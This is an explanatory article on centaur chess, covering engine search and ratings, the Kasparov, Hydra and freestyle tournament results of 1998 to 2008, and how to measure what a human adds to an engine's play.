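# Centaur chess: what human-engine teams show about the value of human direction in competitive play

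## Chess engines, ratings and the forms of human-engine play

In centaur chess, a person plays together with a chess engine, a program that chooses moves by searching future positions and scoring them. A centaur may be one person with one engine or several people with many, as long as a person has the final say on each move. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played the first well-known match of this kind in León, Spain, in 1998, and from 2005 large open tournaments let people and engines enter in any combination. Many readers took the early results as proof that a person plus a machine beats the machine alone, but later results persuaded others that the person adds nothing. Outside chess, an essay in The New Atlantis around 2019 described the centaur as a fashionable model for the future of artificial intelligence, in which machines augment people rather than replace them.

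### Who decides the move

In advanced chess, which Kasparov introduced, both players may consult an engine while the clock runs. The engine suggests candidate moves and checks each player's own ideas, and the players decide every move.

Freestyle chess drops the requirement that anyone be sitting there at all. An entrant may be a grandmaster with a laptop, a group of amateurs with several machines, or an engine running unattended, and the rules leave it to the entrant how a move comes about. In a centaur a person decides; in an unattended engine the program does. A team can also settle on something in between, such as a standing rule to play one engine's first choice unless a second engine disagrees. (Promoters now use the name "freestyle chess" for games that start from a randomised arrangement of the pieces, which is a different thing altogether.)

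Correspondence chess is much older than either. Opponents once exchanged moves by post and now use a server. They have days to spend on each move, and games last months or years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and the player decides which move to send.

### How an engine works

An engine does two jobs, search and evaluation. Suppose White has two candidate moves, A and B, and the engine looks just one reply ahead. After B, Black's two possible replies lead to positions that the engine scores at +0.3 and +0.2 from White's side. After A, they lead to +0.5 and −1.0. Black will pick whatever is worst for White, so B is worth +0.2 and A is worth −1.0, and the engine plays B. A real engine repeats this rule through a tree many moves deep. In symbols, the value of a position to the side about to move is

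V(p) = max over legal moves m of −V(p after m),

and at the bottom of the tree, where the search stops, the evaluation supplies the number.

The example also shows how engines save work. Once the engine has established that B guarantees +0.2, it can discard A as soon as it finds one reply that yields −1.0, without examining the other replies. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. Even with such shortcuts, the tree is too large for any engine to search from the opening to the end of the game. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, put the number of legal positions at 10^40 and the number of possible games at 10^120.

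Engines score positions roughly in units of a pawn. The New Atlantis gives +0.46 as a typical small advantage for White and −2.00 as a decisive one for Black. A small advantage is often not enough to win because chess has a wide drawing margin, meaning that a side can be better by a fair amount and still be unable to win against correct defence.

Engines usually also carry ready-made knowledge. An opening book stores known good moves for the first phase of the game. Endgame tables give the exact result, with best play, for positions with only a few pieces left, so the engine doesn't need to estimate it. Their makers work out these results backwards from every checkmate. CCRL (2026), a group that runs engines against each other and publishes ratings, allows a general book of up to 12 moves and tables for up to six pieces.

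Until about 2017, programmers wrote an engine's evaluation by hand, deciding what an open file or an exposed king was worth and then tuning the numbers. As a result, if the evaluation misjudged a long-term feature of a position and the consequences lay beyond the depth of the search, the engine would get into trouble without any sign of it in the score. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov, won two games against the program Deep Fritz in 2002 by playing quietly for such long-term advantages.

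The AI company DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no hand-written chess knowledge. AlphaZero played against itself and used those games to train a neural network, a large set of numbers adjusted using examples, to judge positions and suggest moves. The New Atlantis reports that in 2017 it beat Stockfish, until then the strongest engine, with 28 wins and 72 draws in 100 games, and later won a 1,000-game rematch by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn. It searched about a thousandth as many positions as conventional engines.

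Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, followed the same approach and became the first to pass 3600 on a long-running Swedish list, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). In 2020, Stockfish's developers kept its very fast search and added a small neural network that ran quickly enough on an ordinary processor. The network at first worked alongside the hand-written evaluation and later replaced it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said AlphaZero had taught him that a player could sacrifice pieces for long-term positional advantage as well as for quick tactical gain. This matters for centaurs because strong players had expected to contribute long-term judgement to the partnership.

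### Elo ratings and the distance between people and engines

Chess players measure strength with a number named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings carries meaning. If one player stands d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.64 per game. The expected score rises to 0.91 with a 400-point lead and 0.99 with an 800-point lead. The lower-rated player's expected score is 1 minus the higher-rated player's.

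An expected score includes half a point for each draw, so it can be much higher than the chance of winning. AlphaZero scored 64 points out of 100 against Stockfish, which corresponds to a rating lead of 100 points, but it won only 28 games and drew the other 72. On the rating list in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess* (Pohl, 2026), Stockfish 17.1 is 48 points below Stockfish 19. It scored 43.2% against Stockfish 19 over 3,000 games, and the formula gives 43.1%. (The agreement doesn't test the formula, since Pohl's software derives the ratings from those scores.) About 64% of the games were draws, so Stockfish 17.1 won about 11% and lost about 25%.

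The best engines are rated about 1,000 points above the best human player. Magnus Carlsen led the December 2026 list of the international chess federation, FIDE, at 2804, the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). Pohl's list of November 2026 has Stockfish 19 at 3905, a gap of 1,101 points, at which the formula would give Carlsen one draw in about 280 games. The CCRL list for fast games, dated May 2026, has Stockfish 17.1 on top at 3792, a gap of 988 points, or one draw in about 150 games.

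Neither figure is reliable as anything more precise than "very large". Adding 500 points to every engine on a list would change none of its predictions, so each list needs an anchor. Pohl fixes Stockfish 19 at 3905. He writes that engine chess has had no human or "realistic" Elo numbers since engines became superhuman, and he labels his own figures "Celo", for computer Elo. Human and engine ratings would be comparable only if people and engines played each other regularly, which they no longer do. Test conditions also change the numbers. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for chess with altered starting positions. Pohl starts his games from openings so lopsided that White won 9,835 of 27,000 games and Black won 40. On CCRL's fast list, which uses a more ordinary opening book, one of the top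 engines drew nine games in ten.

Ratings are safer to compare within a single list. Rybka 4.1, a leading engine of about 2011, is rated 3212 on the CCRL fast list, 580 points below Stockfish 17.1. Under the rating formula, Stockfish would score about 0.97 points per game against it. The engines used in centaur games in the 2000s and the 2020s are that far apart in strength, which affects any comparison of the results.

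### Deep Blue and the León matches

In 1985 Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won all 32 games. In 1996 he beat Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, 4–2. IBM doubled the computer's processing power for a rematch in May 1997, when it examined some 200 million positions a second, and Kasparov lost 3½–2½. He wanted a third match, but IBM closed the project.

Kasparov wrote in 2010 that he had concluded from the defeat that computers are good where people are weak and vice versa, which suggested an experiment: "What if instead of human versus machine we played as partners?" He tried it in León in June 1998, against Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria, one of the leading grandmasters of the day. Each player had a PC running the software of his choice and a database of a few million games. Kasparov describes the match later in the same essay, which is reproduced in full in a Usenet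 thread, Dur (2010), *Garry Kasparov reviews "Chess Metaphors"*. He wrote that the players could concentrate on planning because the engine guarded against tactical blunders, but that the clock left them little time to consult it and the games were far from perfect.

The match ended 3–3, a month after Kasparov had beaten the same opponent 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Hartston (1998), in *Chess*, his column for the Independent, recorded the 4–0 on 7 May. On 15 June he reported that the León match, which he introduced as one of two "rather pointless matches", had finished with two wins each and two draws, and that Kasparov then won a play-off of five-minute games. The Independent's *Chess* (1998) reports that Kasparov, who could consult the programs Fritz 5 and Genius 7, lost the first game but led 2½–1½ after winning the second and fourth.

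Kasparov's explanation was that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The first game of the May match is consistent with this. Hartston's notes show that Kasparov missed a clear win at move 27 and that three moves later Topalov missed the rook move that would have kept him in the game. An engine would probably have shown both players what they missed. Kasparov had also picked an opening from his 1984 match with Anatoly Karpov, expecting that Topalov, who was nine at the time, would not remember it, but in León Topalov could have looked it up.

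Still, ten games is a very small sample. A player rated 100 points above his opponent expects 3.8 points from six games, so a six-game match would often end 3–3 even if the computers did nothing to reduce his advantage. The León match is also evidence only about the gap between two players who both have engines. No engine played there alone, so the result does not show whether Kasparov's judgement added anything to what Fritz would have scored without him. The same limit applies to the later advanced chess events held in León up to 2002, whose players included Viswanathan Anand of India, because they also matched assisted grandmasters against each other.

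### Adams against Hydra

For a while after Deep Blue, people and machines looked closely matched. In 2003 Kasparov drew two serious matches against programs running on commercially available servers. That had changed by June 2005, when Hydra played Michael Adams of England, the world number seven, in six games in London at normal tournament speed. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) gives the score as 5½–½ to the machine, and Adams's one draw came from an essentially lost position. Hydra ran on 32 processors with special chess hardware and calculated 200 million moves a second, according to ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra the execution continues*.

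ChessBase collected reactions to Adams's loss to Hydra. The grandmaster John Nunn had expected Adams to score 1½ points. He pointed out that a year earlier, in Bilbao, the program Fritz had scored 3½ out of 4 against top grandmasters on a department-store laptop, so such strength did not depend on special hardware. He also saw little point in further matches under rules that gave the machine an unlimited opening book and endgame tables. The chess writer Mig Greengard thought Adams had prepared badly and that Hydra had needed nothing extraordinary to beat him.

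Six games are too few to show precisely how large the gap between Hydra and Adams was. By the Elo formula, a score of 5½ out of 6 implies a lead of about 417 points, but if Adams had scored the 1½ that Nunn expected, the lead would have been 191. The statistician Jeff Sonas noted that the usual calculation put Hydra's performance well above 3000, and would have done the same for 55 out of 60. His own method, which allows for the number of games, gave about 2850, against 2806 for Deep Blue in 1997. He still thought it was almost certainly the best result a computer had achieved. A week later, a commentator in Princeton CITP's *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player* concluded that the time had come "to admit that computers play better chess than people".

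Hydra could be beaten, though, when its opponents had more time or more help. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster from Berlin, had recently beaten an earlier version 2–0 in a six-month match. Interviewed for Lutzenberger's *Adams can beat Hydra!*, he called correspondence and over-the-board chess "two extremely different disciplines". Greengard noted that people with laptops had already beaten Hydra soundly in that year's freestyle tournament, which two American amateurs with three computers won.

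## What counts as a human contribution

The two amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle tournament no doubt played better chess with three computers than they would have without them. But their win can't show whether they improved the computers' play.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of recent chess research, put the two questions into formulas. P(X) is the score that X makes against a given set of opponents, H is the person, A is the engine, and H+A is the two of them playing together:

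augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max(P(H), P(A))

Augmentation is positive if the person scores more with the engine than without it. Synergy is positive if the pair scores more than its stronger member would alone, and negative if it scores less. Measuring synergy therefore also requires testing the engine alone, which researchers often don't do. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review of experiments on human-AI teams, collected 1,955 effect sizes, but only 171 came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

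Sometimes the third measurement can't be made. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played better. Nobody can test how much AlphaZero would have learned from the same lesson, so the experiment can show augmentation but not synergy.

The dispute over centaurs is mostly about a third quantity, the human contribution, which is the team's score minus the score of the same machines playing with the same time but without the person. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses a close equivalent called "AI augmentation". The human contribution equals synergy only when the engine is the stronger member. If a strong player scores 0.60 alone, a weak engine 0.40 and the pair 0.55, the human contribution is 0.15 and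 synergy is −0.05. The two could differ in Kasparov's day, but engines are now so far ahead of the best players that the two numbers are the same.

### Why beating a grandmaster is not enough

If an amateur with a laptop beats a grandmaster, the laptop has augmented the amateur, who would have lost without it. To tell whether there was also synergy, we need to know how the laptop would have done alone. By 2005 the best engines could beat grandmasters without help, so an amateur could have made one of them play somewhat worse and still have beaten grandmasters with it.

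In an invented example, four entrants play the same field of opponents, and the Elo formula converts each entrant's score into a rating lead or deficit against that field.

| Entrant | Score per game | Elo relative to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.05 | −512 |
| Engine alone | 0.60 | +70 |
| Person with engine | 0.63 | +92 |
| Engine alone, better hardware | 0.62 | +85 |

Augmentation is 0.63 − 0.05 = 0.58, a gain of about 600 Elo points. Synergy is 0.63 − 0.60 = 0.03, or about 22 points. The person would have gained 0.55 of the 0.58 by letting the engine play alone.

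The scores have to come from the same field because the same difference in score can reflect very different gains in strength. Going from 0.60 to 0.63 takes 22 Elo points, while going from 0.95 to 0.98 takes about 165.

Now suppose the person's effort could have gone toward getting a faster computer instead, on which the engine alone scores 0.62. Against this engine, synergy falls to 0.01, or about 7 Elo points. The faster computer raises the engine's rating by 15 points, and a modest upgrade is enough for that. *Useful data*, a page from the Stockfish project, lists tests in which the engine gained about 12 points from an 8% increase in speed and 21 points from a 16% increase, in games with one minute per side. Extra speed adds fewer points when there is more time to think (the 16% increase added 32 points in ten-second games), so at a slower pace the same 15-point gain would take a bigger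 upgrade.

Differences of 0.03 and 0.01 are also very hard to detect. If half of all games are draws, the team and the lone engine would each have to play about 1,000 games before a true difference of 0.03 reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. For a difference of 0.01, each would need about 9,200. Stockfish's developers write in their *Frequently Asked Questions* that a reliable rating requires tens of thousands of games. People don't play that many centaur games. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) drew on the databases of all official centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017. After they identified the players, their main analysis had 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. That many games could reveal a large human contribution, but could easily miss one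 of 22 Elo points.

### Which baseline is fair

The phrase "the same machines, with the same time" doesn't specify how the engine is set up. A person who consults an engine usually wants to compare several candidate moves, and the engine has to divide its effort among them. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 15.1 lost 97 Elo points in one-minute games when it had to report its two best moves instead of one, and 235 points when it had to report five. It lost strength because the extra moves take time to search. When testers let the engine search to a fixed depth however long that took, reporting two moves made it 46 points stronger. So a centaur may start with a weaker engine than the one that runs unattended on the same computer, and the person has to make up that loss before adding anything. The fair comparison is with the engine in its best setting, since nobody would ask an engine playing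 alone to report five moves.

Equal hardware is a reasonable baseline for judging whether the person's presence helped, and equal cost for judging whether the person was the best use of the money. Equal cost is harder to apply to chess, because many of the people involved were enthusiasts who charged nothing and a computer can be used for many games after it is bought. I would call 0.03 the human contribution in the example and treat 0.01 as a price comparison.

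Openings also affect the result. In one-minute games, the Stockfish project measured Stockfish 17 as 164 Elo points better than Stockfish 14 with one set of openings and 72 points better with another. Balanced openings lead to more draws, which hide differences in strength. The results of a team and a lone engine are therefore not directly comparable if they start from different openings.

### Four levels at which a person can act

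A person can choose moves, decide between engines, prepare and configure the machines beforehand, or set aims and decide when to stop. Each contribution needs a separate comparison.

**Choosing moves.** The person may override the engine by playing something other than its preferred move. An experimenter can measure the effect by having the same engine play alone against the same opponents from the same openings. Checking the quality of the moves afterwards is no substitute. Krakowski and colleagues checked moves with Stockfish 10, which was stronger than any engine available to the players, and found that clearly bad moves were 0.16 times as frequent in centaur games as in ordinary games. This again measures augmentation, because it compares centaurs with people who had no engine.

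**Deciding between engines.** When a team's engines disagree, either a person or a program can choose which move to play. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) paired Maia, a neural network that learned to imitate human players, with a version of Leela Chess Zero, a network of similar strength. Against a weak setting of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela 0.35. Choosing at random whenever they disagreed gave a score in between. The pair scored 0.48 when a second copy of Stockfish chose between their moves, and 0.54 when a network trained for the job did.

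The pair beat its better member by 0.14 with no person involved. If a human selector had reached 0.48 with the same two networks, the team's synergy under the formula would have been 0.08, even though a simple program could do as well. For a team with several engines, the baseline should therefore include both the strongest single engine and the best automatic selector available. The Stockfish copy that served as selector would have scored 0.94 at its deepest setting playing its own moves, but it never scored more than about 0.50 when choosing between the two networks' moves.

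A baseline can be too strict. Almost anything a person does in a team could later become a rule in a program, and if the baseline contained every such rule, the human contribution would be zero by definition. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained selector did not exist in 2005, so a freestyle team from that year should be compared with the selectors that its rivals could have built at the time.

People contribute before a game by choosing the engine, adjusting its settings and building its opening book, even for events in which engines play unattended. The "engine alone" in most comparisons therefore already includes human work. An experimenter can separate this preparation from the person's contribution during play by testing the engine both as downloaded and as prepared. If the downloaded engine scores 0.57, the prepared engine 0.60 and the full team 0.63, the person has added 0.06 in all,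 half of it through preparation.

Krakowski and colleagues found signs that this work matters. They rated each person's skill with engines using earlier results in the same kind of event. Players rated one standard deviation higher were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game, and their chance of losing an unattended-engine game was lower by a similar amount. The second result lost statistical significance in the 74 games for which the engines' own ratings were known, which they attribute to the smaller sample. They controlled for the engine's rating but not for the computer it ran on, so some of the apparent skill may be better hardware. They also tried to explain how people add value in engine-only events but could not, possibly because players keep their settings secret.

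**Setting aims and stopping.** Suppose a centaur needs only a draw in the last round to secure first prize, and its opponent offers one. Playing on would give a 50% chance of a win, 20% of a draw and 30% of a loss, for an expected score of 0.60. The person accepts the draw and scores 0.50. The formula gives a human contribution of −0.10, although accepting the draw raised the chance of first prize from 70% to 100%.

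One could fix this by measuring the chance of first prize instead of the score, but that measure assumes first prize is the aim, so it can't assess the person's choice of aim. The person might equally have wanted to win brilliantly, or to keep a new opening secret for a later event. The score also doesn't reflect a person's power to stop the engine. If they can halt it at any time but never do, the score is unchanged, yet the team differs from one in which nobody has that power.

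Human direction means authority over aims, choices or stopping, whether or not using it raises the score. Given an agreed aim and enough games, researchers can measure the effect of a person's moves, selections and preparation as a difference in points, but they can't measure the authority to set the aim this way. Chess also gives people few occasions to use that authority, because the rules fix most of what a player is trying to do.

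### Whether the useful input moves as engines improve

Ciancarini and Pareschi conclude from the history of centaur chess that where a person can usefully contribute changes as engines improve. Once engines had become much stronger, the useful work shifted from supplying judgement and plans towards choosing, configuring and supervising the engines. They use the term "dynamic complementarity boundary" for the line between tasks where the team outperforms its stronger member and tasks where that member does at least as well alone. They also conclude that a person choosing moves beside a much stronger engine becomes an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve the engine's choice and many to spoil it. The same person may still be useful in setting objectives or handling exceptions.

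Both are interpretations. The survey sorted 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026 by who was playing, which part of the reasoning the researchers examined and how they evaluated it. Seven groups evaluated synergy or complementarity between people and machines. Ciancarini and Pareschi did not measure any team's results themselves. They added the distinction between augmentation and synergy after sorting the studies and did not apply it to them.

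The evidence cited for a moving boundary is Kasparov's recollections and a study by Krakowski and colleagues, which found that a player's ordinary chess rating strongly predicted results in ordinary games but hardly predicted them in games with engines. That fits the idea that playing strength stopped mattering and another skill took over. However, the analysis compares people with each other, not with an unsupervised engine. Even if every operator made the engine play worse, those who did less damage would still win more often. The study also compares kinds of tournament, so it doesn't show a boundary moving over time.

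The error-channel claim rests on an argument about opportunities, which Campagner and colleagues make precise for yes-or-no judgements. When a person works with a more accurate machine and the team follows any verdict the two share, the team beats both members only if its overrides of the machine are right more often than wrong. They also reanalysed seven medical studies. In one, radiologists judged knee scans, saw a simulated AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 80% of the time and the radiologists' final answers 77%. The final answers corrected 203 of the AI's mistakes but replaced 249 of its correct verdicts with wrong ones. The team beat both of its members in three of the seven studies, and in all three the doctors alone were at least as accurate as the software.

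In chess, a person who rarely overrides the engine can do little damage, however much stronger the engine is. A game can also still be drawn after many small mistakes, so a person could make a fair number of inferior choices with little effect on the score.

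## The freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008

Centaurs and unattended engines played in the same field, as they must for the human contribution to be measured, in the PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments, eight online events held between 2005 and 2008. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which was also developing Hydra, sponsored the tournaments. The German computer-chess magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* (CSS) organised them on Playchess, the internet server of the chess publisher ChessBase.

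### The first event

First prize was $10,000. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), 48 entrants from 20 countries played a qualifier in late May. The top eleven joined grandmasters, international masters (one rank below grandmaster) and leading computer teams in an eight-round main section, which 43 entrants started. Each side had 60 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds per move. The top four went straight to the quarter-finals, and the next five competed in faster games for the other four places. The remaining rounds were four-game knockout matches.

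PAL entered two versions of Hydra. Neither reached the quarter-finals, although ChessBase wrote that everyone had expected them to do so easily. The 16-processor machine played as Zor_champ without human intervention and scored 3½ out of 8. The 32-processor machine played with some human intervention and scored 4. The lowest score that earned a play-off was 5. The half-point difference doesn't show the effect of the intervention, because the larger machine had twice the processors and ran a new version that the team had installed two days earlier and not fully tested.

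One unattended engine, Dieb Fritz ("Thief Fritz"), reached the quarter-finals. It ran on a four-processor server that its owner normally used for computer-aided design, and it lost heavily to the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a less powerful computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that a titled player with a computer was generally much stronger than vastly superior hardware alone, because six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. But 32 of the 43 starters had entered the main section directly, as titled players or computer teams. With so many titled players in the field, most of the quarter-finalists would probably have been titled anyway.

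ZackS, a team nobody could identify, won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main section with 6½ out of 8, both times by a full point. In the knockout it beat the international master Jörg Blauert, then Kosyrev, and won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who was working with computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Many spectators suspected that Kasparov was behind the team, but he denied it to ChessBase, adding that "only the moves they played count."

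ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) revealed that ZackS was two friends from New Hampshire. Steven Cramton coached soccer and ran a snowboarding programme at a school, and Zackary Stephen was a database administrator with a master's degree in statistics. Their American ratings, 1685 and just under 1400, were ordinary for club players and about 1,000 points below those of some opponents.

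### How ZackS worked

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary PCs, the fastest with an AMD 3200+ processor. They relied mainly on the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, and sometimes consulted Junior 7 or Gambit Tiger. They also had endgame tables and a database of games.

For each move they first chose candidates, usually three or fewer, either from their own experience of that type of position or from the moves the engines agreed on. They divided the candidates between them and investigated different lines. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared Shredder's and Fritz's evaluations. They listed their knowledge of how each engine evaluates particular kinds of position among their main strengths. Stephen had gained this knowledge through practice, and told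 ChessBase that he had played over 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server.

They also prepared openings in detail. Dobrov had neutralised their usual line in the first game of the final, so in the third they switched to a variation that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. At move 16 they played a pawn advance that he had found in a correspondence game and that was not in the opening books. By then the 15-second increments had given them more time on the clock than they started with, while Dobrov had used some of his. At move 23 nearly all their engines ranked a quiet pawn move first, but they played a queen move that they thought would disrupt Black's only sensible plan. They won the game, and a draw in the fourth gave them the title.

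Their method worked poorly in very complicated positions, where they ran low on time before they could reach a conclusion. They nearly lost one game against Blauert this way, but they won the match.

### Kasparov's conclusion about process

In his 2010 essay, Kasparov drew the lesson this tournament is now best known for, that "weak human + machine + better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. He had been more cautious in 2005. Arno Nickel, the correspondence grandmaster who had beaten an early Hydra, played in most of these tournaments and reported on them for ChessBase. In *Freestyle*, an overview of the series, Nickel (2008) recalls that Kasparov wrote a magazine column about ZackS in 2005 and considered their win an exception.

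Luck alone doesn't explain ZackS's results. ZackS scored 12½ out of 15 before the knockout, 5 points above half. If half of all games end in draws, an average entrant's score over 15 games has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The other sides of Kasparov's comparison are much less certain. His strong computer is Hydra, whose unattended version missed the play-offs by 1½ points in an eight-game section, where the standard deviation is 1 point. The strong humans lost the four-game final by one game, and if two teams are equally good, each has a more than one-in-three chance of winning such a match.

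It is also unclear what "process" covers. Kasparov had no measure of how well each team worked apart from the result, so the evidence that ZackS had the better process is mostly that ZackS won. Some of the team's work did not require a person at the board. An operator could have put Stephen's prepared line into an unattended engine's opening book, and the engine would have reached the same good position with the same time on its clock. Choosing between the engines' suggestions and overriding them is harder to automate.

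Their later results were good but not dominant. In the fourth event one account, Zacks, scored 1½ out of 8, while another, Elissa, which belonged to the team or one of its members, shared third place in the final. ZackS finished in the middle of the fifth final with 4½ out of 9. They were 33rd on the July 2007 freestyle rating list, with a rating of 2616 after 65 games. The highest-rated team with a similar number of games was at 2740.

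The later winners support a narrower version of Kasparov's claim, that skill with engines mattered more than a chess title. Only three of the first seven winning teams included an international master or grandmaster, while Nickel credits all seven with advanced knowledge of engines. But he also credits them all with strong hardware and good opening books, and he does not list the strengths of the losing teams.

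### Winners and unattended engines in the eight events

The second through sixth events each had an eight-round qualifier, followed by a final in which eight or ten teams all played each other. The last column of the table gives the best result by an unattended engine in each tournament where one played.

| Event | Winner | People and engines | Best engine-only result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. May–June 2005 | ZackS | Two amateurs; mainly Shredder and Fritz on three PCs | Dieb Fritz, quarter-finals |
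| 2. March–April 2006 | Zor_champ | An operator in the United Arab Emirates; Hydra on 64 processors | Unassisted Rybka third in the final; another had won the qualifier with 7½/8 |
| 3. June–July 2006 | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, Michal Krasenkow and Iweta Radziewicz; Rybka | Three reached the tie-breaks, none the final |
| 4. September–October 2006 | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek; Rybka, Shredder and Loop | Nebula won the qualifier with 6½/8; Nebula and Jazzled shared third in the final with 5/9 |
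| 5. March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen; Rybka on two computers | Two qualified, then switched to centaur play |
| 6. June 2007 | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich (formerly Radziewicz); Rybka | Mission Control won the qualifier with 6½/8 and came sixth in the final with 4/9 |
| 7. September 2007 | Ibermax | Anson Williams and others | Organisers had abolished automatic play |
| 8. April 2008 | Moro Gamgee (qualifier) | Hans van der Zijden, reportedly with the author of Rybka's opening book | Automatic play still abolished |

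For the eighth event, the table gives the leader of the qualifier because ChessBase published its report before the final. After automatic play was abolished, an operator could still let an engine play alone by copying its moves onto the server by hand, as some had done in the tie-breaks of the third event.

Zor_champ, the winner of the second event, may not have been a centaur. Nickel's *Freestyle tournament* (2006) names four centaurs among the eight finalists and counts four pure engines, which must include Zor_champ. A few months later, in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel reported rumours that the owner used Hydra "in centaur style", together with other engines. In June 2007 he asked whether an engine-only player would become champion "for the first time", which implies that he did not count Zor_champ as one. If Hydra did play alone in the final of the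 second event, an unattended engine won one of the first six events.

Vasik Rajlich led the only team on the list that won twice. He was an international master and the author of Rybka, which had become the most popular engine among freestyle players. He finished second in the second event, behind Zor_champ and just ahead of a copy of Rybka playing without him. Krasenkow, a grandmaster, helped him win the third event but was away for the sixth. Nickel's *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (2006) argued that the human players' positional ideas, rather than the hardware, had made the difference.

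Unattended engines did better in the qualifiers than in the finals. They won three qualifiers, with a combined score of 20½ out of 24. The first winner was a copy of Rybka that Vigi Varkey, a programmer, ran on an ordinary PC in the second event, and Nebula and Mission Control won the later two. In the finals the same three entries scored about 12 out of 25, including 3 out of 7 for Varkey, a figure derived from his total on the 2007 rating list. Nickel attributes the decline to finalists knowing who their opponents are and preparing for the engine's openings. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because the opponents in a final are stronger and whoever comes first out of a hundred entrants has probably also been lucky.

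Sujay Jagannathan entered as Mission Control, running Rybka on 32 processors. Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) gives its average search depth as about 21 half-moves. Mission Control went through the qualifier without losing a game. But in the first round of the final, the centaur Flyingfatman led it into a sharp opening line and then out of its opening book with a relatively new move. Rybka kept moving quickly, ran into an attack beyond its search depth, and resigned after 26 moves.

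The rest of that final gives some of the best evidence for centaurs. Five engine-only entries had qualified. One was Flyingfatman, whose operator had let the engine play the first six rounds of the qualifier alone, and who finished second in the final as a centaur. The other four finished sixth, seventh, eighth and tenth. According to the table in Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007), they scored 8½ points in their 24 games against the other six teams, which is about two standard errors below an even score, if all four continued without human help. But one of those six teams, Klosterfrau, also played mostly without human help. Its operator, the international master Dennis Breder, intervened in only two of his nine games and drew both. His engine scored 4½ in the other seven, including one win on time, and he shared second place.

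Relative to their share of the entrants, unattended engines were over-represented in one final, under-represented in two, and proportionately represented in another. In the second event, 24 of 146 entrants let an engine play throughout, and they supplied three or four of the eight finalists. About 30 engines entered the third and none reached the final, according to Nickel. In the fourth, two of the ten finalists were engines, although Nielsen, who finished second, estimated that engines made up between 30% and 50% of the qualifier (Nickel, *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!*, 2006). In the sixth, about half of the 112 entrants and half of the finalists were engine-only.

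The thinking time may account for part of the pattern. The second event allowed only 45 minutes plus 5 seconds per move. Nickel explained in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the organisers planned to return to the longer time so that people could play "a more constructive role" alongside their computers. The third event, played at the longer time, fits that reasoning, but the sixth used the same time and half of its finalists were engines.

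### Regan's comparison of moves

A tournament yields a handful of results per team but hundreds of moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used the moves to compare freestyle players with engines playing alone. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) covers 850 freestyle performances, each made up of one entrant's games in an event and at least 100 moves long. It compares them with 849 performances by unattended engines in the same years. Half of the engine performances came from computer championships and similar events, and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group that tests engines against each other.

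Regan had Stockfish 4 analyse the positions to a depth of 19 half-moves. He then calculated the percentage of moves on which the player chose the same move as Stockfish, and the player's average error. The error on each move is Stockfish's score for its best move minus its score for the move played. The average leaves out positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. Because players make larger raw errors when they are ahead or behind, he also calculated a version that scales each error to the size of the advantage.

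On move-matching, freestyle performances took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. The two groups were the same size, so freestyle would be expected to take about 50 of the top 100 if both had played equally well. On both versions of average error, freestyle took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

The matching percentage and the average error can rank players differently because the matching percentage ignores how much worse a different move is. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on 60% of moves and loses 0.10 of a pawn on each of the others, for an average error of 0.04. A second player matches on only 50% but loses 0.04 on each of the others, for an average error of 0.02. The first player ranks higher on matching but lower on average error. A mouse slip that worsens the position by three pawns lowers the matching percentage over 100 moves by one point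 but adds 0.03 to the average error. In the third final, one strong correspondence player made two such slips, the first of which turned an equal position into a lost one.

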